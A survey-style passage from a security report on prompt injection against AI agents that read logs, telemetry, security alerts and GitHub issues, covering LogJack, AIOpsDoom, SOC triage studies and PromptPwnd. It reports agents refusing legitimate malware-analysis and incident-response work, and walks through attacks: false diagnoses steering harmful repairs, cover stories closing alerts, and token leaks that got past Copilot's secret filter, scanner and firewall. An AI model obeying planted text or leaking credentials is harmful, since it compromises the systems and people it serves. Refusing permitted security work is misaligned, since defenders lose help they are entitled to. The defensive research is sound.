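These results show that resisting planted instructions doesn't make an agent safe to give broad permissions. They don't show that accidents are generally more likely than attacks. Wang and colleagues built every session around a hazard that an agent had already failed to avoid, so 26% isn't the rate of harm in everyday work. Many of the injection cases also came from published attacks, which developers have had time to train against.

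The accidents involve a different failure to notice. In a model's review of transcripts from 164 harmful Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash sessions, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 sessions a tool result had already shown it. In a separate experiment on the incidents that each model repeated most, adding a warning that stated the hazard and its consequence after every tool result cut Sonnet's harm to 1 of 40 sessions. A neutral note of the same length left harm at 83% or more for all five models.

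Warnings worked better for some models than for others. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model still took the harmful step right after a warning. Warnings also reach the agent through tool results, which outsiders may be able to write to, so a model that follows genuine warnings could also follow false ones.

### What the input filters caught

Shah also checked whether commercial products would have flagged the attacks before they reached the model. The filters recorded their verdicts but blocked nothing. According to *LogJack*, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, the one with the most obvious wording, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail never examined the logs because it didn't inspect tool results. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI caught one attack and also flagged a harmless record. When Shah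 reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its reward programme didn't cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

The filters detected the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the log formatting. He explains that timestamps, severity levels and service names lead classifiers trained on more direct attacks to label the planted text as routine. His comparison can't fully separate the effect of formatting from that of length, because taking an attack out of a log also removes the ordinary text around it.

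A later study, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), supports the general idea that surroundings matter. Liu ran fifteen detectors on tool results from two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless results. One detector, PIGuard, had been trained on most of the attack instructions used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool results, it caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so training on an attack's wording gave it no advantage in unfamiliar surroundings.

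Formatting explains only a small part of the misses in Liu's data. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's results raised detection from 0.5% to 13.2% for the second version of ProtectAI's filter, and from 2.1% to 3.0% for PIGuard. So cleaning up a log before scanning it would probably help these filters only a little.

Shah's claim that log formatting defeats all input-side detection is too broad. In Liu's tests, a Horizon-Labs detector trained on agent-style inputs caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. However, Liu didn't test cloud logs or the commercial filters. AgentDojo's attacks also address the model openly, while Shah's disguised attacks read like repair advice, which gives a detector less to find.

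Attackers can also split an instruction across several log entries. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this evaded filters that examine each entry separately, and succeeded in 76.4% of attempts. The study measured attacks on a model's analysis of the logs, such as hiding an intruder's activity. It did not measure whether an agent ran a command.

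### Limits and newer models

One author, Shah, wrote the attacks in *LogJack*, graded their difficulty and chose the patterns used to score them. The 160 trials per model repeat 32 texts, so they cover less variety than 160 different texts would. Shah tested no production agents. His rates would overstate the danger if a real product offered narrower tools or asked for approval, but they could understate it if a patient attacker wrote better texts.

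Nobody appears to have published a rerun of LogJack on newer models. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, though their incidents with untrusted instructions cover many sources besides logs. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 7% of those sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in 9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. The choice of model still makes a large difference, so a team that moves its log-reading agent to a newer or cheaper model can't assume that it will resist hidden instructions as well as the old one did.

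## False telemetry and automated incident repair

Most of the planted texts in *LogJack* gave the agent a harmful command to copy. An attacker can also plant a false explanation of a fault, so that an AIOps agent doing its ordinary job chooses a harmful repair.

### From alert to repair

In CyberWire's *Research Saturday 11.1.25* (2025), the security researcher Dario Pasquini says the term AIOps first appeared in 2016, when it mainly meant using machine learning to spot anomalies. Agents that respond to incidents came later, with language models.

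An alert, a user's ticket or a scheduled inspection starts the agent. Over several rounds, the agent queries logs, metrics and traces to find the root cause of the symptoms. It then submits a diagnosis and a proposed repair to an engineer or to another agent that can carry out the repair through a shell.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Separate software should check the proposal against policy before anything changes, then try it on a small part of the system and reverse it if it causes trouble.

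The agent needs broad permissions because nobody knows in advance where the next fault will be. Depending on the cause, it may have to restart a service, edit its configuration, roll back to an older release or install a package. An intruder would want to take the same actions. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems.

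### Planting a false cause

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tests whether an outsider can get such an agent to weaken the system it maintains. The attacker has no privileged access and doesn't know which model the target uses, what it logs, or whether a person approves repairs. The target only needs to have a public interface, such as a website, and record some of what visitors send.

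The attacker first scans the target from outside to learn what software it runs, then chooses a harmful repair, such as downgrading a program to a version with a known security hole. A language model writes a short text that gives a false cause for the errors the attacker is about to produce and presents the harmful repair as the remedy. Mentioning software the target runs makes the text more convincing.

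The attacker then sends requests that are meant to fail, so that the application records the planted text. The researchers automated this step with a tool named AIOpsDoom. It collects the requests that a site's pages make during normal browsing, then sends altered copies with the planted text in headers, cookies and form fields. It also requests nonexistent pages with the text in the address. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text.

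The failed requests can also start the agent. In the main experiments, an alert fired when the application returned more than 100 errors within a minute. The agent then investigated those errors and found the attacker's explanation in the records. If an engineer or another agent applies the repair, the attacker can exploit the weakness it introduces.

In one run, the agent checked network errors and memory use before opening the web server's log. An attacker had planted a false explanation there, attributing "page not found" errors to the server's outdated support for encryption. This makes little technical sense, because a server that couldn't set up an encrypted connection wouldn't be able to report a missing page. The agent accepted the explanation anyway and added the server's exact version number, which the attacker hadn't supplied. Pasquini and colleagues worry that such details make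 a false diagnosis more convincing to whoever reviews it.

### How often the attack worked

The researchers attacked three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for AIOps agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, and ran each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker's goal was to add a malicious package source, downgrade a service, or weaken a security setting. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them.

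The attack succeeded in 97% of trials on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel site. (The paper also reports 13 failures in 60 trials on the hotel site, which would make the rate there 78%.) On the hotel site, an outsider could plant text only in the web addresses recorded in traces, where the encoding of special characters garbled it. On the shop, the attacker planted only about one record for every 18 requests. The high success rate there suggests that a few copies of a false explanation can be enough to mislead an agent.

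The attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so these rates don't reliably predict how current models would perform.

The attack doesn't need an alert either. It succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to fool, when the agent ran on a schedule. In a longer version of the paper from 2025, Pasquini and colleagues also tried an alert for 30 failed logins within a minute, much like the rule at the invented online shop, and all ten attacks on the same combination succeeded.

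A trial counted as a success if the agent submitted the attacker's repair as its solution. Another model, o4-mini, judged each trial, and the researchers found no errors in its judgements of the 20 runs they checked by hand. They didn't ask engineers to review the proposed repairs, so the study doesn't show how many a person would have approved.

The applications also had no real fault during these trials, and the errors came from someone sending bad requests. In a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the actual fault, which might make the planted explanation less persuasive.

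### Why filters miss a false diagnosis

For comparison, the researchers introduced the same kind of harmful repair with ten well-known overt prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. They tested these on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. In one run, it correctly blamed malicious or malformed requests and recommended limiting traffic from suspicious addresses.

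Pasquini and colleagues then ran three detectors on each line the agent received to see whether they would catch the false diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. None of the detectors flagged a harmless line.

The paper attributes this partly to the unfamiliar format of telemetry, as Shah did for the filters tested in *LogJack*. More importantly, a false diagnosis fits the agent's task, whereas an overt injection is meant to replace it.

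This problem is hard to fix with better training. An instruction to abandon the current task is suspicious in almost any log, but a false diagnosis could be what a competent engineer would write about some other system. A filter that sees only the text can't check the facts that determine whether the diagnosis is true, such as which versions are installed and whether they work together.

A stricter filter would also block useful messages, since many programs suggest fixes in their error messages. Liu found that detectors that caught many injected tool results at their default settings also flagged about a fifth of harmless ones. One detector labeled a password change confirmation as an attack with 100% confidence.

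The planted texts contained repair advice, which is suspicious in a username. An attacker could make the text less conspicuous by giving only the false cause and letting the agent work out the remedy. The experiments always supplied both, so they don't show how well a false cause would work alone.

Research outside IT operations suggests that false evidence can be very persuasive to language models. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested seven models that resisted plain misinformation. After other language models refined the misleading evidence over several rounds, the tested models' belief scores for false claims rose by an average of 93%. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, found that newer models with separate safety classifiers, such as GPT-5.4, were less vulnerable to fabricated evidence but not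 immune. A detector with a policy written for this attack caught 81% of cases, much better than the general detectors did on telemetry, although the chatbot claims in that study are quite different from fault reports.

Watching an agent for strange behaviour may not help much against false telemetry. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes attacks on agents that analyse company data. False facts in field descriptions or analysts' notes lead the agent to a wrong answer, but it otherwise behaves normally. An AIOps agent that proposes an unnecessary downgrade could look equally normal. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) calls the telemetry case an "input integrity attack", an accurate term because the agent reasons as usual from corrupted evidence.

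### Replacing the visitor's text

AIOpsShield, Pasquini and colleagues' defence, removes everything a visitor could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious. This is feasible because an application's own code produces most of its telemetry from a limited set of templates, and visitors fill in only certain fields.

The defender finds those fields by running AIOpsDoom against the application before deploying the agent. A harmless marker word replaces the attack text, and any record that contains the marker has a field an outsider can write to. A language model then drafts a pattern that splits this type of record into its parts, and software tests the pattern on several examples with random text in the outsider's field. No outsider has supplied any text at this stage, so an attacker can't mislead the model.

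Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the patterns and replaces the visitor's text before the agent sees it. Here is a shortened record from the social network, logged when someone tries to unfollow a user who doesn't exist. VISITOR_TEXT stands for whatever the visitor sent as the username.

```
Raw:    08:51:02 warning errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR User: VISITOR_TEXT is not registered
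Agent:  08:51:02 warning errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR User: User#12 is not registered
```

The agent still gets the time, severity, error code and the fact that the user isn't registered. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can tell whether fifty errors came from one name or fifty different ones. Engineers can still read the original text in the log store.

None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. This is good evidence that the replacement works, but weaker evidence that the setup finds every dangerous field. The researchers used the same tool to map the fields and to carry out the attacks, so any input the tool overlooked would have been missing from both. They argue that defenders have the advantage of being able to read their own source code and add inputs the tool missed.

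AIOpsShield had little measured effect on diagnosis when no attacker was involved. Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 benchmark tasks three times each, succeeding in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

However, the tasks covered only two kinds of fault: a missing database user and a wrongly configured network port. Neither requires the agent to know what a visitor typed. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time even without AIOpsShield, so those tasks couldn't show whether it made the agent perform worse. The result supports using AIOpsShield for infrastructure faults like these, but a team should test it before relying on it for other problems.

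### Where the defence fails

Sometimes an agent needs the visitor's text to diagnose a fault. If a shop's search page crashes whenever a query contains a certain character, an agent that sees only a label in place of the query can't find the bug. Agents that investigate attacks through security logs can likewise need text the attacker wrote. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a system that traces attacks partly through the commands an intruder ran, which can include misleading text. The paper suggests removing the parts of a command that have no effect, then checking what remains against the rest of the reconstructed attack.

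Manivannan and Alharthi propose keeping text from outsiders in cloud logs, but limiting its length, neutralising special characters, and marking it clearly as data. This preserves more evidence than AIOpsShield does, but a false diagnosis short enough to fit the limit could still mislead the model.

Pasquini and colleagues accept that AIOpsShield also can't protect an agent from attackers who can poison sources it doesn't clean. Such an attacker could deliver the false diagnosis by filing a support ticket, altering a repair manual or installing a malicious tool. An attacker who controls several of these sources can make them appear to confirm one another, so asking the agent to cross-check them wouldn't help. Pasquini and colleagues also warn that some telemetry may have too little structure for the patterns to work, and recommend that people check the patterns. A new release that changes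 a log message could also stop the patterns from working, so a team would need to repeat the setup as its application changes.

Limiting which repairs an agent can make would reduce the harm from false diagnoses, whatever their source. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model can only choose from a closed list of actions. Ordinary software turns the choice into a command and checks each argument. A false diagnosis could then lead the agent to add a malicious package source only if the list allowed it. But the agent could still take a permitted action at the wrong time or on the wrong machine.

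Bilal and colleagues recommend trying a repair on a small part of the system first, which would catch repairs that break something. The trial might not catch a downgrade to a vulnerable version, because the old version may run well until someone exploits it. To catch that, the trial would have to check security as well as whether the service still works.

### Falsified success metrics

False telemetry can consist of data alone, without any sentences. In a position paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent that chooses Python libraries by how often each has worked in the past. An attacker submits false reports that a secure library failed and a malicious one succeeded, and the agent then recommends the malicious library to other users. The example is hypothetical, and they did not test it or report a real case.

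Still, the mechanism is plausible wherever software on users' machines reports its own results. As with Sentry's public keys, the service may have no reliable way to tell a real report from a fake one. Prompt-injection filters have no instructions to detect, since each report may contain only a library's name and whether it worked. Masking those fields would remove the information the agent needs to make its choice.

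Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the events clients sent with those the analytics system received, checking whether one source accounts for most of a tool's failures, and auditing changes to the definition of success. The first check can reveal tampering in transit, but it won't catch a client that sends false reports, because the sent and received reports will match. The second could catch a careless attacker, but one who spreads false reports over many accounts would be much harder to spot. A safer design would use success rates to rank only libraries the team has already approved, so that false reports could lead to a poor choice but couldn't introduce a malicious library.

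## Security alerts triaged by language models

In a security operations centre, a language model that triages alerts can do harm even if it has no tools and makes no repairs. If it labels a real attack as harmless, the people who could have stopped the attack may never look at it. An AIOps agent misled by false telemetry, by contrast, does harm when someone applies its repair.

### What happens to a closed alert

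Most security alerts are false alarms. Teams write broad detection rules to avoid missing attacks, so a rule often matches activity that looks suspicious but is normal for that company. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of review, called tier-1 triage, where someone either closes each alert or escalates it for deeper analysis. A closed alert may get no further review.

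A language model can label an alert as benign or malicious, summarise the incident, or recommend a response. In some security operations centres it only advises an analyst, while in others it can close alerts itself.

Models wrongly dismiss many alerts even when nobody is trying to fool them. Tsegai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity and let it search the surrounding logs. An attack had caused 225 of the alerts. None of the tests involved planted instructions, yet the model dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts even with the best of five common ways of organising the investigation.

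The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With the best method, it dismissed 80.0% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 27.6% when at least one search found some. An attacker might exploit this by changing addresses between steps, so that a search for one address misses the rest of the attack, but the study didn't test this.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. This cut the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1%. The system sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the 18.0% that came from the attack. However, the researchers designed it after studying errors on the same alerts,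 and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, so it may do worse on other attacks.

### Four kinds of planted text

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tests what further mistakes an outsider can cause by planting text for the model to read. The attacker can send traffic to a company's public services but has no account, and the model has no tools. A single request can carry both the attack and the planted text. For example, a request that tries to insert a database command through a web form can also include a message to the model in its User-Agent header.

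For each test, the researchers generated 200 artificial log records, 120 of which recorded attacks. They planted text in one attacker-writable field of each attack record. The text took one of four forms: a command for the model to ignore its instructions, a false claim that a SOC administrator had cleared the record, an imitation of the end of the log followed by a fake verdict, or instructions made to look like encoded data.

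The researchers tested gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, without a defence and with each of three defences. The first put each field in labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second also replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder. The third used the tags but, instead of replacing phrases, restricted the output to a few fixed answers.

Telling the model to ignore its instructions never got an attack record labelled benign, although a scripted stand-in for the model had predicted that it usually would. Text disguised as encoded data failed in every test. The other two kinds often worked, as these success rates show:

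| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, suspicious phrases replaced | Marked, fixed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
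| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

An attack on a recommendation counted as successful if the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalating. With 120 attack records per test, the margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why the defences didn't add up

Averaged over all four kinds of text and all three tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with phrases replaced and 11.8% with fixed answers. The paper concludes that each layer helps, but the last setup left out the phrase filter, so it didn't just add a layer to the previous one. The researchers never tested all the defences together.

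The averages also include two kinds of attack text that almost always failed. For the two kinds in the table, the average success rate is 22.5% with phrases replaced and 23.5% with fixed answers, so fixed answers were no better overall. An attacker who knows this would use the texts that work, so the 11.8% average underestimates the remaining danger.

False authority became more effective against labels when the researchers restricted the model's answers, with its success rate rising from 15% to 33%. The paper suggests that with fewer possible answers, the false claim was more likely to make the model choose "benign". The software that forced replies into the fixed format may instead have turned some uncertain replies into "benign". The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Fixed answers keep the attacker's wording from reaching the analyst, but they can't prevent a wrong verdict,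 because "benign" has to be one of the options.

### Why summaries fared worst

Forged structure succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries but only 17% of undefended labels. Writing a summary involves more decisions than assigning a label, including which evidence to mention and how confidently to state the conclusion. The forged ending also gave the model a conclusion to repeat.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A summary counted as a successful attack if it left the attack out or followed the planted instruction, while a label counted only if it was "benign". But the model doesn't seem to have been leaving attacks out anyway. No summaries failed when the records contained text disguised as encoded data, so the forged structure must have caused most of the 96%.

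According to the paper, none of the summaries with forged structure contained an explicit benign label, so software that checked only for such labels would miss the successful attacks. The count of zero is doubtful, because the paper's own example of a successful attack contains the statement that the record "has been classified as benign".

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the model read one record at a time. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tests planted text in one record among many. Software searched a log store for suspicious events and gave the results to one of five small open models to summarise. The text, planted in a User-Agent field, was meant to make the summary tell analysts to report the incident to the attacker's email address. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

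The attack succeeded 60.4% of the time when one record among 10 was planted. It never succeeded with one among 50, even though the search passed the planted record to the model every time. It also never succeeded with one among 100, but the search never returned the planted record in that case, so the result doesn't measure how well the models resist the attack. Repeating the planted record in a set of 10 lowered the success rate to 13.6%, possibly because the copies looked like noise.

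However, a large log is a poor defence because analysts narrow their searches when they investigate an incident. Emerging Evaluations Project points out that small organisations and quiet periods also produce small sets of records. The project isn't peer reviewed, and larger models may resist the attack better. But the test is a good example of how a model can cause harm without tools, since an analyst who followed its advice would tell the intruder what the company knew about the break-in.

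### Cover stories and newer models

The crude texts in *Poisoning the Watchtower* may no longer work well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 in a simulation of a large cloud company, with a prompt that told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed texts that told the models to ignore their instructions or classify the activity as benign made flash-lite close one attack case. They did not make Gemini 4 close any.

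Canale then had another model write the planted text, see whether the alert was closed, and try again if it wasn't. The texts that worked were cover stories. One claimed that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix, and another put a ticket number in a field meant for justifications.

Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 cases before the attacker added anything. When the attacker added cover stories, it closed 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without a cover story. With cover stories, it closed 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt, with no further successes in four attempts. Both samples are small. An outsider would rarely see the verdict, so the first-attempt rates are a better guide to ordinary attacks, unless the attacker can practise on a copy of the system.

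Marking fields as data does little against a cover story. Cover stories work like the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry, but may be even harder to spot because companies do authorise unusual work and record the reason.

*The Weight of Evidence*, a DEF CON 34 poster by Microsoft researcher Wilson, reports that changing one attacker-controlled field could change a triage agent's verdict while its reasoning remained coherent, so reading the agent's explanation may not reveal the error. Wilson recommends first monitoring the alerts that the agent closes silently, because an analyst will at least see those it wrongly escalates.

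Canale limits the damage the model can do by restricting which alerts it can close. Ordinary software combines related warning signs into a risk score and sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The model may close the others only if it reports high confidence. In three simulations, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, but it missed four attacks in three further simulations.

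One attack often raised several alerts, which also helped. When Canale repeated the cover-story test on seven attacks in this system, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach. These results probably overstate how well the system works, because the simulation had unusually complete logs. When Canale ran the detectors on real authentication logs, they found the simulated intruders only once without raising more false alarms than analysts could handle.

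### False trails and blocked analysis

An attacker may also want to waste analysts' time or stop them from reaching a conclusion. *Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON 34 poster by Salesforce researcher Seymour, lists both goals alongside suppressing alerts and triggering tool calls chosen by the attacker. Seymour identified which attacker-writable fields a working log system kept, then tested whether text in each field reached the agents and influenced them. This is more realistic than adding text directly to a prompt, because a real log system may shorten or drop a field before the model sees it. The poster's abstract gives no success rates, so it doesn't show which of these attacks are common or easy.

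In LevelBlue's tests, summaries named the wrong computer. Such an error could lead an analyst to investigate that computer while the intruder continued elsewhere. Even an analyst who quickly recognised the mistake would have less time for other alerts. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, mixing the attacks with far more ordinary activity, one detection system's success rate at a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. Deliberate false alarms would probably have a similar effect.

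A model can also refuse to analyze an attack because the request looks like a request for help carrying one out. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes a case at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When its team investigated a security incident, commercial model services blocked their analysis of material from the attack, so they switched to GLM 5.2, an open model they could run on the company's own computers. There is no sign that the intruder planted text to cause the blocking.

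An attacker might make a model refuse a task by putting dangerous-looking material in a log field. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 34.3% of legitimate malware-analysis tasks and 18.9% of incident-response tasks, but no log-analysis tasks. The danger therefore seems greater later in an investigation than when a model first reads the logs. If the software closes an alert when the model refuses, the refusal has the same effect as a benign verdict. Sending such alerts to a person would prevent that, but an attacker could still use up the person's time.

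### Decoys that collect hostile text

Decoys such as Manivannan and Alharthi's storage bucket seem to avoid the false-alarm problem, because any contact with them deserves attention. But they also expose the investigating agent to the text they collect from intruders.

Blocking uploads would reduce the amount of text intruders can write, but they can still put text in the requested file name and the User-Agent string. The bucket that Manivannan and Alharthi built blocks public access, so an intruder needs working credentials to reach its contents, whereas a decoy on the open internet could collect text from anyone.

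Their agent focuses on activity around the decoy because searching the whole account would cost more and return mostly harmless events. This also means the intruder wrote a larger share of what the agent reads. Emerging Evaluations Project's results suggest that planted text could be more effective in a small set of records like this, although neither study tested decoys with planted text.

The agent must also base every factual claim in its reports on the evidence. This rule discourages the model from inventing details, and the researchers found no unsupported claims in ten test reports. It might not stop a planted lie, because an object name containing a false statement is part of the evidence. A safer report would attribute the statement to the object name instead of repeating it as fact.

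If a system groups events by fields that the cloud provider records, an intruder can't split up an investigation by changing the User-Agent string, but can still split it by pausing. In one test, a 20-minute pause made the agent treat one intrusion as two unrelated incidents, because the system ended each session after 15 minutes without activity.

Decoys can still be useful despite these problems. Whatever an intruder writes, the provider records that someone touched the bucket and which access key they used. The company could use ordinary software to disable that key without first asking a model to interpret the intruder's text.

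### Comparing independent sources

An investigator can catch some lies by checking them against a source the attacker can't write to. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to reconstruct an intruder's steps after the intruder has erased or altered some of the logs.

The system uses a language model to suggest a step missing from the reconstruction, such as a program connecting to a particular server. Ordinary software then looks for a matching record in another source. For a network connection, the addresses, port numbers and protocol must match exactly, and the times must be close. The system reports a match as verified. Without a match, it can keep the suggestion as a lead for an analyst, but it stops when the reconstruction relies too heavily on guesses.

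In a test where the researchers suppressed 30% of the relevant logs, 90.4% of the links in the system's reconstructions were correct, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary agent with equivalent search tools. Both used GPT-4o, so the checking process probably explains much of the difference.

Zhao and colleagues then added forged network records designed to match false steps, equal to 5% of a computer's daily total. The share of links that were correct fell to 81.7%, and the share of reconstructed paths containing an impossible step rose from 7.0% to 14.6%. When the attack also removed 30% of program-start records, the share of links that were correct fell to 76.1%, and the share of real links the system found fell from 81.5% to 60.4%.

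Forged records can fool the system because it accepts a match from any one surviving source. Requiring two sources to agree would make forgery harder, but the system would then reject true steps whenever an intruder had erased one of the records. The forgery test used a public dataset with fewer kinds of records than the researchers' own, so it doesn't show how well the system would do with more sources to compare.

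An intruder can also stop the reconstruction by erasing enough evidence. With 70% of the logs missing, the system stopped before finishing in 95.7% of investigations and found 27.3% of the real links. Stopping is better than inventing an attack path, but the analyst still doesn't learn what happened. The method needs at least one useful source that the intruder didn't erase or control.

The intruder in these tests could already run programs and tamper with logs, while someone who can only fill in a login form has much less power to forge evidence. But records aren't independent if they all copy the same form entry. For example, a username typed into the form may appear in a web log, an alert and a support ticket, but all three records repeat one person's claim.

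Cross-checking can help with cover stories too. If a justification cites a ticket, the software can check whether an employee opened it and whether it covers the work. In Canale's simulation, where no attacker planted text, the share of attacks that flash-lite kept in view fell from 30% to 21% when it lost access to the company's records of people, devices and services. Such records would be less useful against an attacker who cites a real ticket for similar work, because the model would still have to judge whether the ticket explained the activity.

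## AI code review and issue triage in build pipelines

Like security teams, open-source projects receive more reports than people can comfortably read. Most projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue or propose a change by opening a pull request. Many maintainers now have an AI agent read both first. The agent sorts issues, looks for duplicates or reviews the proposed code, then posts its answer on the same page.

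### From an issue title to a leaked token

The agent runs in the project's build pipeline. On GitHub, a workflow file lists each automated job's steps, the events that start it and the credentials it can use. When someone opens an issue, GitHub can start a temporary machine and run the agent there before any maintainer has seen the issue.

The job holds credentials because the agent needs an API key to call its model and a GitHub token to post comments or add labels. Jobs that publish releases also hold tokens for registries such as npm and PyPI, where other developers download software.

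Outsiders usually propose changes to a project from a fork, their own copy of it. As a partial protection, GitHub by default withholds the project's secrets from jobs started by a fork's pull request. An AI reviewer needs a key to call its model, so some maintainers use a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which does provide secrets. Jobs started by a new issue can also use the project's secrets, because no fork is involved.

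An attacker can write an instruction in the title of an issue, which the workflow copies into the agent's prompt. If the model follows it, the model requests a tool call that reads a token from the job's environment variables, the named values that programs inherit when they start. If the agent then posts the result as a public comment, the attacker can read the token.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted components for GitHub's pipelines, distinguishes this from attacks that pass through the model's answer. For example, a workflow might ask a model for a label and paste the reply into a shell command. An attacker who controls the reply could then run code even if the model has no tools.

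### PromptPwnd and Google's issue sorter

The security firm Aikido disclosed a set of these flaws in December 2025 under the name PromptPwnd. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported the disclosure on 4 December. The main example was the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where a Gemini model sorted new issues.

Google's workflow put the title and body of each issue into environment variables before adding them to the prompt. This is a standard defence against shell injection because the shell treats the contents of a variable as data. Daelman points out in *PromptPwnd* that it does nothing against prompt injection, since the model still receives the same text.

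The agent could run only commands that print text or that view, comment on or edit an issue. Aikido filed an issue about a broken login button and included a passage below it written to look like additional project instructions. The model edited the issue and put its Gemini key and GitHub token in the body. Restricting the commands didn't prevent the leak, because the agent had access to the job's secrets and could publish them by editing the issue.

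Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and took no Google secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman also says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but that only some workflows had confirmed routes to exploitation. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws. Its Gemini test is convincing evidence that the attack was possible but gives no indication that criminals had used it.

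### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published a post describing similar attacks on three products, two of which he worked on with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces the post. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the servers intruders usually use to direct their malware. Guan needed no such server because GitHub carried both his instructions and the stolen keys.

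The attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review planted commands in the title of a pull request. Claude ran them and reported the job's credentials as a security finding, which the workflow posted as a comment. The output also went into the job's log, where an attacker could collect it with less risk of being noticed. In the attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action, an issue title and a series of comments led the agent to post its API key publicly.

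GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack, because GitHub had added three protections around the model. A filter removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, a scanner checked each commit for secrets, and a firewall restricted network connections. Guan got past all three:

- The filter covered only the shell. Other programs in the job still held the credentials, and the shell could inspect their environments.
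- The scanner looked for the usual prefixes of GitHub tokens. Base64, a common way to rewrite data as plain letters and digits, disguised them.
- The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, so the agent sent the credentials out in an ordinary commit.

The Copilot attack also needed a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but Copilot reads. The maintainer would have seen only a harmless request for help with debugging.

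Guan demonstrated all three attacks as a researcher, which isn't evidence that outsiders stole keys from working projects. He also acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default. An outsider could therefore use a pull request to steal Claude's key only where the maintainers had chosen a trigger that supplies it.

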